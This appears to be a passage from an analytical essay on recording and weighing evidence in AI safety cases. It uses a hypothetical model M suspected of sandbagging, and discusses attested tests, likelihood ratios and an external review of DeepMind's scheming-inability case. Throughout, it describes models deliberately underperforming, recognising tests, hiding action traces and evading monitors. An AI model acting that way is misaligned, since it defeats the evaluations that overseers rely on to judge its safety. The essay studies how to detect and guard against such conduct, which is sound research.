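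The other is an assurance claim point, a small black square marking where a separate argument explains why the evidence or the link deserves confidence. The working group illustrates it with an imaginary insulin pump whose safety argument relies on a design document. One confidence argument covers whether the document is trustworthy, including whether the engineers used the correct version and whether the word processor could have corrupted it. Another covers whether the document is appropriate, since a patient might have altered the pump. For each doubt, the author looks for contrary evidence and considers how much the safety argument would be weakened if the doubt were justified.

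This separates a document's reliability from its relevance, which is useful for AI evidence. A transcript in which M writes that it should do its best may be authentic and still be weak evidence of M's motives. The working group warns reviewers about this kind of case, because they can easily challenge valid evidence when the fault is in the inference from it. But assurance claim points are optional, so an argument without one for the grading report still follows the rules.

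### Claims, Arguments, Evidence

The other main notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), has fewer parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, an argument is the rule that links a claim to its support, and evidence is the lowest level. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* defines evidence as something that establishes trustworthy facts directly relevant to a claim.

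That definition assumes the evidence is trustworthy, which is what a reader of a system card most needs to find out. An author who puts a report in the evidence box has already vouched for it, and the diagram has no obvious place for the reasons. CAE's argument box could hold them, as in "the institute ran this test itself, so the developer could not have altered the scores", but authors don't always use it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template for AI safety cases in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument in between. A reader of such a diagram can't see where the evidence came from or why it is enough.

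### Assurance 2.0, step by step

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a stricter version of CAE that makes authors explain more of their reasoning. Its first rule is to use evidence in two steps. In the lower step, the evidence supports a "measured claim", which describes what the evidence is. In the upper step, the measured claim supports a "useful claim" about what the evidence means for safety.

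For M, the measured claim might be that judge J-2 flagged 300 of 10,000 transcripts for sandbagging and staff confirmed 103. The useful claim might be that M sandbags in about 1.5% of runs. The second follows from the first only if the judge catches about 70% of real cases, because 103 divided by 0.7 is 147. In an ordinary GSN diagram, an author could attach the grading report directly to the 1.5% claim without stating the 70% assumption.

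*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses an example from the Second World War to show what kind of mistake the separation can catch. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The counts were accurate, but this conclusion ignored the fact that they came only from planes that had survived. The correct measured claim was that a plane can survive heavy damage to the fuselage, so the engines needed the armour.

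Assurance 2.0 also requires a written explanation, called a narrative justification, for every inference. Many inferences need a side-claim too, which states a condition under which the inference is valid. In one example from the 2020 paper, an argument that a testing process is sound needs a claim that the tests were run on the actual software, and a side-claim that the argument covers every way the process could go wrong. For AI, the equivalent of the first claim is that the tested checkpoint is the one the developer released. Anthropic put its version of this claim for Mythos 5 in a footnote.

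Authors can turn an argument they expect to use often into a theory, a reusable template with its own justification. A theory of grading by models could require authors to fill in the judge's name, its error rates, and who labelled the examples used to measure them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, argue that standards bodies should publish theories instead of guidelines. This seems right for provenance, because a blank field is much easier to notice than an ignored guideline.

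The last part is the defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim, an item of evidence or the step between them. The 2020 paper divides defeaters into rebutting ones, which are evidence that a claim is false, and undercutting ones, which show only that the evidence offered for it is not good enough. Doubts about a source are nearly always undercutting. If the developer wrote the grading report and had a reason to play down sandbagging, the report is weaker support for the 1.5% figure, but the figure may still be correct.

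The rules for handling defeaters keep to this distinction, so when an ordinary defeater succeeds, the claim it affects becomes "unsupported", not "false". Even an uninvestigated doubt has this effect. The author then has to refute the doubt, change the argument or the system, or openly accept the doubt as a remaining risk. A critic can therefore stall an argument just by noting that the developer paid the tester. That is a nuisance for the author, but the objection and the reply both stay on the record.

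This is how each part could record the source of M's result:

| Part of the case | What it normally holds | What it could record about M's source |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence package | Results, methods and tools | "The developer's evaluation team ran checkpoint M-7." |
| Measured claim | What the evidence is | "J-2 flagged 300 transcripts, and two employees confirmed 103." |
| Narrative justification | Why the inference holds | "The estimate allows for cases that J-2 missed." |
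| Side-claim | A condition for the inference | "J-2 catches about 70% of real cases." |
| Theory | A reusable argument | Required blanks for the judge, its error rates and who measured them |
| Defeater | A specific doubt | "The developer measured the 70% on staged examples, which were probably easier." |

In their 2024 paper on confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby write that authors must usually include a description of provenance with their evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby do not prescribe what the description should contain, so "internal testing" might be enough. Neither of the main notations requires such a description.

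Their example is a test oracle, the means of deciding whether a test result is correct. Suppose engineers validated the oracle on the previous version of a system, and the requirements have since changed a little. That validation doesn't cover the changed requirements, and the authors give it no weight without further information. A judge model is a test oracle, so the same objection applies to a developer that validated its judge on last year's model. Readers can notice the problem only if the description of provenance includes versions and dates.

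The full method may be too demanding for frontier AI. Bloomfield and Rushby want arguments so complete that no credible new information would change the decision, which they think requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody understands a large language model that well. But they allow for unfinished arguments, and suggest marking a weak step with a side-claim that reads "something missing here". An honest case for M would contain several of these. Part of the method is still usable, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies it to an argument about cyber misuse.

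### Formats made for recording sources

The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a specification from the Object Management Group, a standards consortium, for software that stores assurance cases. It defines the kinds of record a case can contain and how they may connect. According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Metamodel Specification Version 2.2* (2021), SACM's argument part includes references to artefacts and treats the link from evidence to a claim as a separate element. An author can therefore comment on the link separately from the evidence.

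Unlike either notation, SACM also has a part for the artefacts themselves. An artefact, such as a test report, can have a version and a date, and other records describe the activity that produced it, the technique, the resources and the participants. For M, the author could link the grading report to the grading run, and the grading run to the evaluation team. It is less clear where to put the judge, J-2. Listing it as a participant would be more informative than listing it as a technique, like a statistical method, because the latter would hide the fact that J-2 made the judgments.

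PROV handles this better. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published it in 2013 as a general format for recording where data came from. It has three basic types of record:

- An entity is a thing, such as a file, a dataset or a published number.
- An activity is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software with some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

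PROV's links point backwards, from a result to what it came from. The table traces M's sandbagging figure from the model checkpoint to the system card, using PROV's names for the links.

| Record | Type | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint M-7 | Entity | `wasAttributedTo` the developer |
| Test run | Activity | `used` M-7 and the task set; `wasAssociatedWith` the evaluation team |
| 10,000 transcripts | Entity | `wasGeneratedBy` the test run |
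| Judge J-2 | Agent | `actedOnBehalfOf` the evaluation team |
| Grading run | Activity | `used` the transcripts and the grading prompt; `wasAssociatedWith` J-2 |
| 300 flags | Entity | `wasGeneratedBy` the grading run |
| Staff review | Activity | `used` the flags and the flagged transcripts; `wasAssociatedWith` two employees |
| Count of 103 confirmed cases | Entity | `wasGeneratedBy` the staff review |
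| "About 1.5%" in the system card | Entity | `wasDerivedFrom` the count of 103 and the 70% estimate; `wasAttributedTo` the developer |

A reader can trace the published figure back to its sources. Two employees and a judge model interpreted the transcripts, the developer's own team used the judge, and the developer reported the result. A single label such as "second-model inference" would leave out the employees. If the developer releases a later checkpoint, M-9, the reader can also see that the figure is for M-7.

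The author still has to decide whether to record the model as an entity, an agent or both. The table treats M-7 as an entity that the test run used, which suits a test of behaviour. If someone quotes a sentence from a transcript as M's account of its own motives, M should also appear as an agent, which PROV allows, with the sentence attributed to it. Readers would then know that the sentence is self-report, which they could not tell just from knowing that it came from a test run.

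The table also omits the history of the 70% estimate, including who wrote the staged examples and who labelled them. PROV does not require a complete history, so a developer could leave out an awkward step and still publish a valid PROV file. Software that checks the record for errors would not necessarily flag the omission.

Anyone can also write a false provenance record. The developer wrote the record of M's test, so for an outsider the whole table is a developer assertion. PROV's "bundle" feature lets an author treat a set of records as an entity and state who made it, but this gives no reason to believe the records.

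### Signed logs and attested tests

Cryptography can make some parts of a record hard to fake. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the fingerprint. An evaluator can put the hashes of the model, the test and the results in a log, sign each entry with a secret key, and include in each entry the hash of the one before. If anyone then alters an old entry, its hash will no longer match the one stored in the next entry. If outsiders keep copies, they can also detect whether the evaluator has rewritten the whole log.

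A signature proves only that the holder of the key signed the entry. A developer could run a weaker model, record the stronger model's hash, and sign the entry. To rule this out, the computer that runs the test has to produce the record itself, in a way its operator can't interfere with.

Some modern processors can do this with a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed area whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's operating system cannot read it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a design for checking how an AI system assesses funding applications, describes how an outsider verifies an enclave through remote attestation. The outsider sends a fresh random value, and the processor returns a signed report containing that value and a hash of the code and settings with which the enclave started. The signing key traces back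 to the chip's manufacturer, and the random value shows that the report is new.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs AI tests inside an enclave. After each has checked the enclave, the developer sends it the model and the auditor sends it the test code and questions, all encrypted. Neither can see the other's files. The enclave runs the test and produces a signed statement that binds the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and the statement goes into a public log. Later, a customer can use the model inside an enclave and receive proof that the model answering is the one that was tested. That would settle whether M-7 is the model on sale, but only for customers who use it this way.

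The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor without an enclave. Its reported cost was 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but the second figure seems to compare ordinary processors without the enclave to a graphics processor. At the published prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, the enclave cost nearly 50 times as much as the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable graphics processors to reduce the overhead to about five times.

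The model also had to be compressed to fit in memory, and it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test. The uncompressed model scored 58.9% on the graphics processor, though the context size also differed. The enclave can prove that the developer made the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. If the compressed model does slightly worse on a test of dangerous abilities, the full model could look safer than it is.

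An attested run would answer some doubts about M's result and leave others untouched:

| Doubt about M's result | Does attestation answer it? |
|---|---|
| The developer changed the score afterwards | Yes |
| The developer tested a different model from the one it named | Yes, if the hash identifies the named model |
| M had seen the questions in training | No, though the enclave keeps the developer from seeing them during the test |
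| The judge model was inaccurate | No, but the record can identify the judge and its prompt |
| M recognised the test and held back | No |
| The questions did not measure the danger | No |
| A bad result never reached the log | Not by itself |

The last row matters because of selective reporting. Schnabl and colleagues assume that attackers may intercept messages but exclude attacks that cut off the service. A developer that controls the machine could perhaps stop an unwelcome result from reaching the log, and nobody would notice unless the log already listed the test.

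Users also have to trust the company that makes the secure hardware. Researchers have found several ways to attack secure enclaves, including some that exploit how memory is addressed. Running the same test on hardware from several vendors would make a false result harder to produce, but it would give attackers more chances to steal the model or the questions, since they would need to break only one enclave.

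Attestation is therefore most useful when the main doubt about the evidence is whether the developer was honest about what it ran. It would have added little to METR's evaluation of Sol, where the main difficulty was how to score a model that cheated, because an enclave would have certified all three of METR's estimates equally well.

### What AI safety cases record today

Most proposals for AI safety cases don't record provenance in nearly this much detail. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* reviews 112 studies, collected up to August 2025. It counts about 40 that clearly use empirical evidence, such as tests and attacks by human testers, and only six that clearly use mechanistic evidence, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Many of the cases do not specify how independent or recent their evidence is, whether anyone could reproduce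 it, or how it connects to the claim. At most a tenth of the studies link their claims to monitoring after release.

These methods come mostly from academic papers and templates, so they show what researchers propose rather than what companies keep on file. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* recommends that authors state the quality of each item of evidence, including its independence, and what changes would require a new check. This would record part of the evidence's provenance, but a statement of independence is a poor substitute for the tester's name, because the author decides what counts as independent.

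Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that researchers working on frontier AI have mostly written about safety cases for the decision to release a finished model. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes did not crash. They add that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing their record in older industries, and that this record doesn't support AI safety cases that leave out the methods behind it.

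AI developers make many safety decisions before a model is finished, such as which data to filter out and what to reward, and they could record those decisions at the time. AI safety cases still have to rely more on testing the finished product than aircraft safety cases do, because aircraft engineers work to a specification, while AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

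Such a record might have helped Anthropic, whose first answer to METR about training pressure on the chain of thought was mistaken. A list, made during training, of each reward and the parts of the model's output available to it would have let staff look up the answer. Training software already handles most of this information, so saving it in a format like PROV should take far less work than reconstructing it shortly before a release.

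## How much weight should each kind of evidence carry?

A good provenance record for M's results would show who ran each test, on which version of the model and with which judge. A reader would still have to decide how much each result should change their mind. Evidence from any source supports a claim to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false.

### The likelihood ratio

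Imagine 1,000 models like M, of which 800 do not sandbag and 200 do. An outside laboratory gives all of them a test designed to expose sandbagging. Of the honest models, 720 (90%) pass, and of the sandbagging models, 40 (20%) pass. So 720 of the 760 models that pass, or 94.7%, are honest. Someone who knew only that M was one of the 1,000 should be 80% confident in its honesty before the test and 94.7% confident after a pass.

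The general rule comes from writing one probability in two ways. Let C be the claim and E the evidence, and let P(C | E) mean the probability of C given E. The probability that C and E are both true is P(E) × P(C | E), and it is also P(C) × P(E | C). Setting these equal and dividing by P(E) gives Bayes's rule:

P(C | E) = P(C) × P(E | C) / P(E)

The same rule holds for "not C", the claim's being false. Dividing the first version by the second removes P(E), which is usually the hardest part to estimate:

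**P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]**

The left side is the odds on the claim after the evidence. The first bracket is the odds before the evidence, and the second is the likelihood ratio. For M, the odds start at 800 to 200, or 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5, so a pass raises the odds to 18 to 1, which is a probability of 18/19, or 94.7%. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

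People often consider only the numerator of the likelihood ratio. They note that a result is exactly what we would expect from an honest model, but a dishonest model might produce it just as often.

### Four pieces of evidence about M

Suppose a reader starts 80% confident that M does not deliberately underperform, and then gets one piece of evidence of each kind. The results and all the probabilities below are invented. The last column gives the reader's confidence if that piece of evidence had been unfavorable: the developer declined to make the statement, M admitted to sandbagging, the monitor found something, or M failed the outside test.

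| Evidence | Probability if M does not sandbag | Probability if it does | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards | Confidence if it had gone the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer states that M does not sandbag | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 86.4% | 33.3% |
| M denies sandbagging | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| A monitor model finds nothing | 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.25 | 90.0% | 40.0% |
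| M passes an outside test | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 94.7% | 33.3% |

M's denial is the most probable result in the table if M is honest, but it is almost worthless as evidence because a dishonest M would deny sandbagging too. The developer's statement is stronger evidence because some developers would know that their model sandbags and stay silent. Others may not know, which is why the second figure for the statement is as high as 0.60.

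If the four pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once someone knows whether M sandbags, one result doesn't help them predict another, the reader can multiply the ratios. The product is about 16.4, which raises the odds from 4 to 1 to about 65 to 1, or 98.5%. Real evidence is often not independent, and the 98.5% is then too high.

The other three together raise the reader's confidence to 93.6%, slightly less than the outside test does alone. All four reduce the reader's doubt from 20% to 1.5%.

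The last column is a way to check whether a piece of evidence was worth collecting, because evidence can raise confidence only if a different result would have lowered it. The developer's silence would have lowered confidence as much as a failed outside test, although its statement raised confidence much less than a pass. Evaluators therefore have good reason to ask developers specific questions, as METR does, and to publish which ones the developers declined to answer.

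### Which of the numbers are guesses?

In a real case, the starting confidence of 80% and the eight probabilities would all begin as guesses. Researchers could measure some of them by training copies of M to sandbag, giving those copies the outside test and counting how many pass. They could also run the monitor on the same copies. But staged sandbagging may be easier to catch than real sandbagging, so a measured pass rate of 20% would probably be too low.

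The developer's two probabilities are harder to measure. The developer's record of corrected statements gives some idea of how often it is wrong, but it includes only the errors somebody found. Nobody has a good way to measure the starting confidence. A reader who began at 50% would end at 94.2% after the same four results. One advantage of reporting the ratio is that the two readers could agree that the evidence multiplies the odds by 16.4, even though they would disagree about M.

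The most important guess is probably the chance that a sandbagging M passes the outside test. The next table varies only that figure.

| Chance that a sandbagging M passes the outside test | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence after the outside test alone | Confidence after all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 94.7% | 98.5% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 85.7% | 95.6% |
| 90% | 1 | 80.0% | 93.6% |

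At 60%, the remaining doubt after all four pieces is 4.4%, about three times what it was at 20%. At 90%, a pass provides no evidence, even if an outside party ran the test and reported it honestly. A model that recognises the test and adjusts its behaviour would raise this percentage, so an unchanged test can lose its value from one model to the next.

### How Assurance 2.0 weighs evidence

Assurance 2.0 has a formal step for weighing evidence. Evidence comes from measurement and is never certain, but a logical argument needs true premises. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, safety case authors weigh the evidence for each premise and, if it is strong enough, proceed as if the premise were true.

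This keeps the argument readable, but the remaining doubt about each premise can add up. If a conclusion depends on five independent premises and each is 95% likely, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. Assurance 2.0 has a separate technique for calculating the conclusion's probability from those of its premises, and a case with many premises needs it.

Authors can choose among several measures of weight. One, named after the philosopher Ellery Eells, subtracts the probability of the claim before the evidence from the probability after it. Keynes's measure divides the probability after by the probability before and takes the logarithm. For the outside test on M, the Eells figure is 14.7 percentage points, and the ratio in Keynes's measure is 1.18. For a reader who started at only 10%, the same pass would give 23.3 points and a ratio of 3.3. The likelihood ratio is 4.5 for both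 readers because it depends on the test and not, like the other two measures, on the probability the reader started with.

Bloomfield and Rushby found that all the measures can be rewritten in terms of those two probabilities, before and after. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* says it is still useful for experts to consider several of them, since each gives a different perspective. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which applies logic software to Assurance 2.0 cases, repeats Bloomfield and Rushby's view that confidence "cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement".

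Another reason to use such measures is to counter bias. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a set of technical notes on self-driving vehicles, recommends a measure that treats a claim and its counter-claim symmetrically. Anyone using it has to consider both how the evidence could support the claim and how it could count against it. For M, that means filling in the "if it does" column, which a developer's staff least want to think about.

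### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. They claimed that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause such harm: top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness, meaning usable knowledge of its own circumstances. They also claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests designed to stand in for them.

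Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the argument using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, about four person-months in all. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Robin Bloomfield, one of the seven authors, helped create Assurance 2.0, so the review is not a neutral test of the method.

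The reviewers praised the case for setting out its argument and some of its weaknesses more openly than most public justifications for releasing a model. They also welcomed DeepMind's release of the tests, which lets outsiders repeat them. But they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had meant it only as research. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

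### Evidence that turned out to be an analogy

The requirement for top human-level stealth rested on the premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." If ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled employees, a model under similar supervision would have to be as stealthy as those employees. In its diagram, DeepMind labelled the evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples".

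Barrett and colleagues looked for the threat modelling and the examples and found neither. DeepMind's paper contained a short paragraph stating that oversight of employees has historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over the company. The reviewers called this an "intuitive analogy". It depends on three further premises:

- Ordinary oversight has in fact prevented severe harm by insiders.
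- Companies will oversee AI agents at least as closely as they oversee people.
- AI systems resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight.

DeepMind did not establish any of these, and doubts it had listed itself counted against the last two. For example, it had noted that models can act much faster than people and that economic pressure may lead a company to supervise them less. In the terms used for M, the premise was a developer assertion, although its box was marked as evidence.

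The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Both incidents resulted from access to a powerful system and the failure of ordinary checks, without any stealth.

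CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument was about deliberate sabotage. But DeepMind had claimed that supervised people "cannot" cause severe harm, and one clear exception refutes that. If an innocent mistake can get past the checks, sabotage that looks like one might too.

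A second label, "expert consensus," was too strong for the evidence behind it. DeepMind used it for the claim that a model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm, citing a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra and a 2024 paper by Ngo and colleagues. The reviewers agreed that Cotra's report supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but found that it does not specify how much. DeepMind's citation also left out that Ngo and colleagues discuss alignment failures that require no situational awareness.

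### Moderate and weak confirmation

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered on a verbal scale from strong, moderate and weak confirmation through "mixed or neutral" to disconfirmation.

| Claim in DeepMind's case | Reviewers' judgment |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate confirmation |
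| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tasks | Moderate confirmation |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak confirmation |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak confirmation |
| The model fails the awareness tasks | Moderate confirmation |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak confirmation |

The evidence moderately confirms most of the narrow claims about how the model did on DeepMind's tasks. It only weakly confirms the claims that matter for deployment, because a model could fail these tasks for reasons other than lacking the ability, or could gain the missing ability from the tools and information available in real use.

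Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the evidence. In one, the model had to carry out a forbidden action and hide the traces. In the other, it had to phrase banned content so that a monitoring system would miss it. A model with excellent stealth should do well on both, so poor results are evidence against excellent stealth. A third test involved long-term strategic rule-breaking, but a model could fail it through bad planning. Another, about influencing a person's decisions, measured persuasion as much as stealth.

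The awareness tests gave less evidence than their number suggested. Nine of the eleven required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers did not count those nine as separate pieces of evidence. Most of the tests also lasted only one session, so they could not detect awareness that a model builds up through memory. A model that fully understood its situation but chose not to act on it would have failed in the same way.

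Sandbagging is therefore a gap in DeepMind's case, as it is in the imaginary developer's case for M. DeepMind acknowledged that sandbagging was possible but gave no argument for ruling it out. The problem is worse here than in a biology test, because a model with the abilities that these tests look for would also be better at recognising the tests and failing them on purpose.

### Why the reviewers gave no numbers

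Barrett and colleagues gave three reasons for not reporting likelihood ratios for the case. First, the probabilities would have been highly subjective. Second, the pieces of evidence overlapped, so nobody could simply multiply their ratios. Third, more precise arithmetic would not settle the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use.

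The first two reasons are sound. The third seems less decisive, because reviewers who disagree about whether results carry over are disagreeing about how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false. One reviewer might think a dangerously stealthy model would fail DeepMind's tasks 10% of the time, and another might say 60%. Writing down both figures would show exactly where the reviewers differ and what experiment could help, though it would not settle the disagreement.

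Two team members did the weighing. They found the process valuable because it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but the outputs "were not directly useful". They advise other reviewers to try it if time permits.

The published judgments fit that verdict. The short reasons given for the moderate ratings describe what one would expect if the claim were true. Only the longer discussion compares this with what one would expect if it were false. The reviewers also describe two of the stealth tests as nearly neutral in one place and as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in another. Such differences are easier to miss in words than in numbers, though numbers would have given a false impression of precision.

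Most of the review's useful findings came from elsewhere. The reviewers found that threat modelling was missing when they looked up what a label referred to, and they found the CrowdStrike objection by searching for counterexamples. They had already noted many of their concerns when each of them first read the case alone. Weighing evidence is most useful after someone has checked that the evidence exists.

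The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant the case as research. They acknowledged this, and said they had set out to show that the system was not safe, to counter the developer's bias toward finding it safe. They also wrote that the gaps they found reflect the state of the whole field.

The reviewers doubted that any number of behavioural tests could be enough. For systems that could cause severe harm, engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and the reviewers know of no method for showing this just by observing what a system does. Outside tests of M's honesty are probably not independent, because a model that can fool one can probably fool the rest. Treating thirteen of them as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, would raise the odds that M is honest from 4 to 1 to more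 than a billion to one, a figure nobody should believe.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in the same month as the review, puts more of the burden of proof on the developer. It introduces a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when, without further safeguards, its abilities in these areas mean Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Weak evidence that a model lacks these abilities would not be enough to keep it below the level. The framework also defines stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight, a much lower threshold than the top human level used in the 2025 case.

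A model at this level gets periodic assessments of the remaining risk, which can also take account of its alignment and Google's defences. A full safety case is required only at the higher, "critical" levels. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report on a newer model, includes an assessment against the new level. The report's chapter on chemical and biological risks has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

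### The Admiralty code

Other fields have graded evidence from mixed sources for much longer. Intelligence services use the Admiralty code, which NATO has adopted. An officer gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
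| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The two ratings can differ. An A5 is an improbable report from an excellent source, and an E1 is a report from an unreliable source that other sources have confirmed. Readers of a system card also need to separate the source of a claim from its quality. If a developer with a good record makes an uncheckable statement about M's training, the statement might rate B6. If training logs later confirmed it, only the number would need to change, making it B1.

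F and 6 are also useful because they let officers record that they don't know. A new model has no track record of reporting on its own motives, so F is a more accurate rating for M than C or E.

The code has two weaknesses for safety cases. Officers tend to give matching ratings, such as A1 or B2, because a good source makes the information seem more credible. Neither rating covers relevance, so an authentic transcript of M promising to do its best could rate A1 and still be almost no evidence of whether it did. Anyone who uses the code has to state which claim they are rating and add a likelihood ratio or some other judgment of how much the information bears on that claim.

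### GRADE

Medical researchers use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). A panel that writes treatment guidelines considers all the studies on an outcome, such as deaths or side effects, and gives a single rating of its certainty about that outcome: high, moderate, low or very low.

Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers only watch what happens, traditionally starts at low. The panel then moves the rating. It can lower it for five reasons:

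- risk of bias in how researchers ran the studies;
- inconsistent results between studies;
- indirectness, when the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones the panel cares about;
- imprecision, when there is too little data;
- publication bias, when unfavourable studies may have gone unpublished.

The panel can raise the rating if the effect is very large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have made the treatment look worse than it is. It publishes its reasons, so a critic can dispute a particular step.

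All five reasons for lowering a rating have close equivalents in AI evaluation. Indirectness covers the reviewers' main objection to DeepMind's tests, that results on artificial tasks may not carry over to real use. Publication bias is the medical form of selective reporting. METR's wide range for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is an example of imprecision.

But medicine has better grounds for its starting levels. Randomisation removes a known source of error, because it stops sicker patients from ending up in one group more than the other. Having an outside organisation test a language model reduces the motive to shade the result, but it does not fix a comparable flaw in the test. The outside tester may use the same kinds of task, and the model may be just as aware that it is being evaluated. GRADE has also loosened its starting levels, and now lets observational studies start at high if the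 panel assesses their bias with a sufficiently strict tool.

### Should the four kinds have a fixed ranking?

A standard for AI safety cases could set a fixed ranking of the four kinds of evidence, perhaps external observation first, then second-model inference, developer assertion, and self-report. The likelihood ratios in the example about M follow that order.

A fixed ranking is attractive mainly because nobody can adjust it to suit a result. A developer that weighs each piece of evidence separately can always find a reason to trust the favourable test most. A ranking is also quick to apply, and readers can use it to compare companies. It would give some protection against being swayed by a model's sincere-sounding statements, the danger that led Šekrst to propose excluding such statements altogether.

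But evidence of the same kind varies too much in strength for this to work. In the example, the outside test's likelihood ratio ranged from 18 down to 1, depending on how often a sandbagging model would pass. At 1.5, the test was weaker evidence than the monitor and about as strong as the developer's statement alone. Apollo Research judged that the low rates in its three-day test of GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence either way, which amounts to a ratio close to 1 for an external observation.

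How sources should be ranked also depends on the claim. Take the claim that training never penalised M's written reasoning. Suppose the developer reports that it inspected a random sample of what the reward system received and found no reasoning text. If it would report this 95% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 9.5. An outside laboratory can only check whether M writes openly about cheating. M might do so 60% of the time if the claim is true and 40% if it is false, a ratio of 1.5, so the developer's report is much stronger evidence here.

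The best evidence that M recognised it was being tested may come from M itself. If M writes "this looks like an evaluation" in 40% of the runs in which it has noticed the test and 2% of those in which it has not, that sentence has a likelihood ratio of 20. An outside tester who judged only how realistic the scenario looked could hardly provide evidence that strong.

DeepMind's safety case shows another limit of ranking evidence by source. DeepMind's own staff produced nearly all the test results, so a ranking would have given those results equal weight. But the reviewers found that two of the five stealth tests provided most of the support. Ranking by label would also have meant taking "threat modelling and examples" at face value.

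A fixed ranking would also create a bad incentive. If any outside test automatically outranked a developer's own work, the developer could commission a short, easy test and present it as its strongest evidence. It would then have less reason to fund a careful internal investigation, even for questions that only an insider could answer.

The case for judging each claim separately is therefore stronger, but if the judge is an author with a product to release, they will tend to choose favorable probabilities. GRADE suggests a workable compromise, in which a standard sets a starting level for each kind of evidence and the author may move it only for a published reason. METR's evaluation of Sol would start high and move down because it was imprecise and relied on facts from OpenAI. Anthropic's admission that training had put pressure on the chain of thought would start low and move up because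 it was specific and weakened the company's own argument.

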